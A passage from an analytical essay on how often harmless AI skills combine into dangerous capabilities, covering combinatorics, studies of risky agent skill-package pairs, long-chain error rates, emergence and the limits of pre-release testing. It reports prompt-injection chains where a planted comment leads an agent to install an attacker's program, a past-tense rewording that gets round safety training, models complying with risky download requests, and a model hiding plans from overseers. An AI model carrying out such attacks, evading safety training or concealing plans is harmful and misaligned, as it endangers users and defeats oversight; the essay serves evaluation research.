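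aₖ₊₁ / aₖ > (k + 1) / (N − k)

With 101 skills, there are 33 times as many triples as pairs, so a model would complete more triples than pairs if its success rate on triples were more than about 3% of its rate on pairs. For GPT-4, it was 72%. LLaMA-2-70B's success rate fell from 28% on pairs to 2% on triples, but it would still complete more triples (about 3,300) than pairs (about 1,400). It failed on all 100 sets of four skills that it tried. However, a success rate of just 0.08% would be enough to complete as many sets of four as triples, and a model with that rate would fail all 100 more than nine times in ten.

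The condition is harder to meet when few skills are relevant. If a field involved only ten skills, GPT-4's success rates would let it combine 42 pairs, 109 sets of four and 61 sets of six. The rapid growth in the table depends on there being many skills that could plausibly go together.

### What share of combinations is hazardous?

The closest measurements of hₖ concern skill packages for agents, not abilities that a model has learned. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 1,520 packages from ClawHub, a public marketplace, and recorded what each allowed an agent to do, such as reading files or sending data over the internet. Under their rules, 651 packages were individually safe, which gives 211,575 possible pairs.

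An automatic scanner flagged 22% of the pairs because the two packages together allowed one of ten forbidden combinations. For example, an agent with one package that reads files and another that sends data could leak the files. A human reviewer, helped by two language models, then checked a sample of 200 flags. The results implied that only about 18% of all flags pointed to a real risk. Wang and colleagues project that about 4% of the pairs are risky.

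The share looks far smaller if the combination also has to work in practice. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, searched for chains of packages through which text planted by an outsider could pass and cause damage. In one example, one package reads public comments on a software project and another installs and runs programs. An attacker writes a comment that leads the agent to install the attacker's program.

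Li and colleagues found 612 such chains among 13,598 packages that had passed ClawHub's security review. On average, 79% of the chains worked in tests with nine combinations of model and agent software. The packages form about 92 million pairs, so they found roughly one chain per 150,000 pairs. The search followed only a limited number of links from each package, so it may have missed many chains.

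The two estimates differ by a factor of about 6,000, largely because they count different things. Wang and colleagues count pairs that give an agent the abilities it would need to cause harm, while Li and colleagues count chains where one package's output can drive the next. Many combinations that look dangerous don't work in practice. For one model, attacks succeeded on only 17–18% of the chains chosen by simpler methods, such as matching labels, compared with 86% of those chosen by the full method.

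Neither study shows how the hazardous share changes as sets get larger. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves that every package in a safe combination must be safe, though safe packages can still form an unsafe combination. The proof relies on the fact that a combination can do everything its parts can. For the same reason, any set that contains a hazardous pair is hazardous, so the hazardous share would rise with size. If 1% of pairs were hazardous and spread at random, about 14% of sets of six would contain at least one such pair.

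But most of those larger sets add no new danger, since four of their six skills are irrelevant. For an evaluator, the important sets are the minimal ones, which become harmless if any one skill is removed. Their share could fall steeply as sets get larger, because few harmful tasks may need six different skills.

Software testing offers a rough analogy, because many faults appear only when a program has a particular combination of settings. *Combinatorial Modeling and Test Case Generation for Industrial Control Software using ACTS* (2018) cites evidence that combinations of six or fewer settings trigger software failures, and that most faults need only a few. If hazards behave similarly, few of them require many abilities at once. But *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) found that tests covering every pair of values caught on average only 52%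 of the faults planted in industrial software, and tests covering every set of four caught 60%. Some of the remaining faults may have needed larger combinations, and others may have depended on timing.

The next table shows how much this matters by applying three different trends to GPT-4's results. The share of hazardous pairs, 1%, is an assumption made only for illustration.

| Skills per set | Hazardous share stays at 1% | Share falls tenfold with each added skill | Share falls thirtyfold with each added skill |
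|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| 3 | 1,133 | 113 | 38 |
| 4 | about 21,000 | 212 | 24 |
| 5 | about 285,000 | 285 | 11 |
| 6 | 3.7 million | 368 | 5 |

If the share falls tenfold with each added skill, larger sets still contribute more hazards than smaller ones. If it falls thirtyfold, most of the hazards within reach are pairs and triples, so evaluators can reasonably concentrate on those. The growth in possible combinations is therefore a reason for concern, but it can't show that large dangerous combinations are common.

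### Why an average success rate can mislead

The formula also assumes that a model succeeds on hazardous sets as often as on others of the same size. Skill-Mix picks its sets at random, whereas a dangerous set has to serve a purpose and may need specialized knowledge. Yu and colleagues removed from their original list any skills that were hard to combine with others or too specialized to suit many topics. A technical hazard might need skills like these, so GPT-4's scores may overstate how often it would succeed on such hazards.

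GPT-4 failed on 71% of sets of six skills, so its failures could include every dangerous set. They could also fall on harmless sets instead, because developers train models heavily on code, and a model may be better at combining hacking skills than at fitting a syllogism and a metaphor into a text about sewing.

An average success rate of 29% could mean that a model always completes 29% of the sets and never completes the rest, or that it completes every set 29% of the time. If a set counts as within reach when the model succeeds at least half the time, 368 million sets of six are within reach in the first case and none in the second. An attacker who can try repeatedly would prefer the second case, because every combination would eventually work.

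Scores for short texts also don't carry over to long chains. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for simulated 3D worlds and run it in stages. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored only about a fifth as high at 13 steps as on short sequences, even though Fable 5.1 was running in Anthropic's coding software. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's coding software. So some of the strongest models of 2026 still have trouble with long chains, but how much depends partly on the software they run in.

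Even when a model combines its abilities successfully, the result may not cause harm. Musheno, writing for CSIS, describes expertise, money, materials and access as steps toward harm. AI can supply some of them, but a person still has to supply the rest. Musheno cites a study in which people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus if they used a leading model. Someone would still have to carry out that protocol in a laboratory.

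### Count, success rate and frequency

"How often harmless skills add up to dangerous ones" can mean three things, and weakness at combining skills affects each differently. The number of dangerous combinations within reach may grow with the number of skills combined, even while the success rate on each combination falls. That growth matters to an evaluator who has to protect against every possible misuse, but not to a person who wants one particular result, because other combinations don't help if the one they need keeps failing.

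The success rate matters most to the stranger with the platform photo, who gains nothing from a model's ability to combine metaphors with folk physics. If his three steps succeed 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, the chain works 36% of the time. Improving the weakest step to 80% would raise that to 58%.

How often dangerous combinations occur in actual use also depends on the number of attempts, which is why Jones and colleagues forecast rare behavior at the scale of deployment. It depends, too, on whether the model agrees to help. Wang and colleagues asked models to download and run a program with risky pairs of packages installed. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted the download in all 39 trials and the whole sequence in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate comparison that changed only the installed packages, compliance was highest, at 17 of 18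 trials, when none were installed. In these trials, the models' willingness mattered more than which pair of packages was installed.

### When would the weakness last?

Weakness at combining skills could permanently prevent models from completing a dangerous task if the task requires a long chain of steps, mistakes stay hidden until the end, and something keeps the error rate from falling. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because error rates usually fall as models improve. They may stay high when information is missing. If two trains leave the woman's station at 7:42 and her photo shows neither, even a better model can't tell from the photo which one she takes. Unclear laboratory results pose the same problem.

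If a model can repeat checkable steps until they work, a chain's chance of success depends only on the steps that nobody can check. Suppose each of 32 steps succeeds 90% of the time. If nobody can check any of them, the whole chain succeeds 3% of the time. If 16 are checkable, it succeeds 19% of the time, and if all but four are checkable, 66%. Someone who makes hidden mistakes visible, perhaps by adding a test halfway through, can therefore make a task feasible without a better model.

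The constant success rate is a simplification, since Ord now thinks that agents' failure rates fall as tasks go on.

The weakness may also last where a model has to combine facts without writing out the steps, because the theoretical limits apply most directly there. That would hinder a model that hides its plans from overseers, but not a person who lets the model write out as many steps as it needs.

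The most general reason for the weakness to last would be a plateau, where larger models stop getting better at combining skills. Dangerous combinations that today's models can't manage would then stay out of reach. In the Llama 3 family, the gap stopped shrinking between 70 and 405 billion parameters, but those models were answering without writing out steps, and newer models have kept improving on long tasks. There is little evidence so far of a plateau that would also limit a reasoning model with tools.

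### When is it only a delay?

If a model can tell which steps failed and repeat them cheaply, weakness at combining skills mainly makes a task slower and more expensive. If training can also improve the ability to combine skills, as it did in experiments with short texts and string functions, the weakness postpones dangerous combinations until models improve. Attacks on undefended networks meet all these conditions, and models have gone from never finishing AISI's simulated attacks to regularly finishing some of them.

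Repeated attempts help much less when nothing checks the answers. Sinha and colleagues found preliminary evidence that taking the majority answer from several attempts only slightly increases the number of steps a model can execute. Voting worked far better in the million-move puzzle, where the system voted on every move.

Many real tasks combine both situations. A model might write and test a program in minutes but then need a person to obtain materials, gain access to a building or interpret a doubtful result. Better composition would speed up the first part and leave the second almost unchanged. Because parts of the same task can differ in this way, biology as a whole shouldn't be classed as protected, or hacking as a whole as exposed.

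### Why a delay can end abruptly

A small improvement in each step can turn near-certain failure into frequent success. The table shows this for a chain of 32 steps, the length of AISI's simulated attack on a company network. It assumes that all steps are equally difficult, that errors are independent and that one error ruins the chain.

| Success rate per step | Whole chain succeeds | Chance that ten test runs all fail |
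|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 71% |
| 95% | 19% | 12% |
| 98% | 52% | 0.06% |
| 99% | 72% | almost zero |

If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, an evaluator who runs the test ten times will probably see it fail every time. A model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will usually finish the test.

Each further doubling of the chain also requires a smaller improvement in the success rate per step. To complete the whole chain in half of its attempts, a model needs a success rate per step of 95.8% for 16 steps, 97.9% for 32 and 98.9% for 64.

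In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI calculated from METR's results that the length of software tasks that models complete with 80% reliability has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. If a 32-step chain followed that trend, models' success rate would rise from 90% to 99% per step, and from 3% to 72% on the whole chain, in about 14 months. Real attacks won't follow the trend so neatly, but evaluators could easily have little more than a year between first seeing models succeed rarely and seeing them succeed routinely.

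Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this arithmetic explains many abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. The GPT-3 family seemed to improve abruptly at arithmetic problems when they counted only perfect answers, but the improvement was smooth when they measured how far each answer was from the right one. With more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance.

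Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under just two scoring methods. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only for ranking the right multiple-choice option first.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) reports a similar jump on questions that took up to seven steps. For example, a model had to work out someone's age from Korean customs and forms of address, then name their zodiac animal. Models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ elementary calculations solved almost none of the questions, and scores rose sharply above that level. A straight line fitted to the weaker models predicted how well the stronger ones did on every intermediate step, but not on the final step.

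Son and colleagues suspect that errors had accumulated, because the last zodiac step was simple division. That is plausible, but accumulating errors should bend the curve gradually over the later steps, not only at the end. Their test also had just 100 questions, and another language model judged where each answer went wrong.

Some jumps in ability may be more than an effect of scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a smoother measure can hide real change if it doesn't test whether a model can tell right options from wrong ones. It reports that some abilities still appear suddenly when the scoring gives partial credit for confidence in the right answer.

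For dangerous tasks, the dispute matters less than it may seem. An attacker who completes 31 of 32 steps may get nothing, so all-or-nothing scoring fits his situation. The jump in harm can be real even if the underlying skills improve smoothly. Smooth improvement mainly helps evaluators, who can get early warning by measuring single steps and shorter chains.

The warning may be brief, however. On the trend above, models would go from completing half of all 16-step chains to completing half of all 32-step chains in only about four months. Evaluators also need to test some short combinations as well as the separate steps. In the adding task of Sinha and colleagues, models were much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them than when they had to do both, so separate tests would have made them look more capable than they were.

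### What does a failed test show?

Before releasing a model, a developer may test it on a dangerous task and find that it fails. How much this shows depends first on the number of attempts. If a model fails in all of ten independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. After 100 failures and no successes, the upper limit is about 3%. A limit that low may be reassuring if an attacker gets only one attempt, but not if the attacker can try a thousand times.

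The limit also applies only to the tasks in the test. If one combination in a thousand is both dangerous and within reach, 100 randomly chosen tests will miss all such combinations about 90% of the time. Evaluators can do better by basing tests on known threats, but they may not think of every threat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that tests before release cannot reveal all the ways a model might fail, partly because people use models for so many purposes. It notes, for example, that rewording a harmful request in the past tense can get around a model's safety training.

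Evaluators can also underestimate a model when their tests stop covering the more dangerous abilities. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) explores this theoretically. In one scenario, the rate at which tests detect dangerous abilities falls to 10% once these abilities pass a certain level. Beyond that level, the evaluators' estimate falls further behind what the system can do. Something similar could happen to evaluators who test only small sets of skills as models learn to combine larger ones.

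Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, make the more basic objection that a test proves what a model can do only when the model succeeds, since a failure may just mean that evaluators used it badly. On one benchmark of a common type of software memory error, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the errors. After other researchers changed the software around the model, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several.

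Barnett and Thiergart also warn that a model that can do only some parts of a dangerous task, or that narrowly fails at every part, might learn what it lacks from information in the prompt. Such a model would look safe in a test that didn't provide this information, but a knowledgeable user could supply it.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do. I find this convincing about a model's full potential, but a failed test can still be good evidence about what less capable attackers can do. They accept that evaluators can probably get more out of a model than amateurs can. If specialists with better tools, more attempts and no safety filters fail repeatedly, a curious teenager with the same model will probably fail too. Such failures are much weaker evidence about what a government agency could do, or about a downloadable model that anyone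 can train further.

A failed test therefore supports a claim about one version of a model on particular tasks, with particular tools and a particular budget. These can change quickly. AISI found that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack that the earlier one had not. Musheno recommends testing again after any material change in performance. By the same reasoning, evaluators should repeat a test when somebody trains the model further, improves its harness or makes long runs much cheaper.

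How long the result stays useful depends on why the model failed. If the task required materials the model couldn't obtain, getting better at combining skills won't change the outcome. If the model completed 20 of 32 steps and then ran out of tokens, the result may be out of date as soon as someone pays for a longer run.
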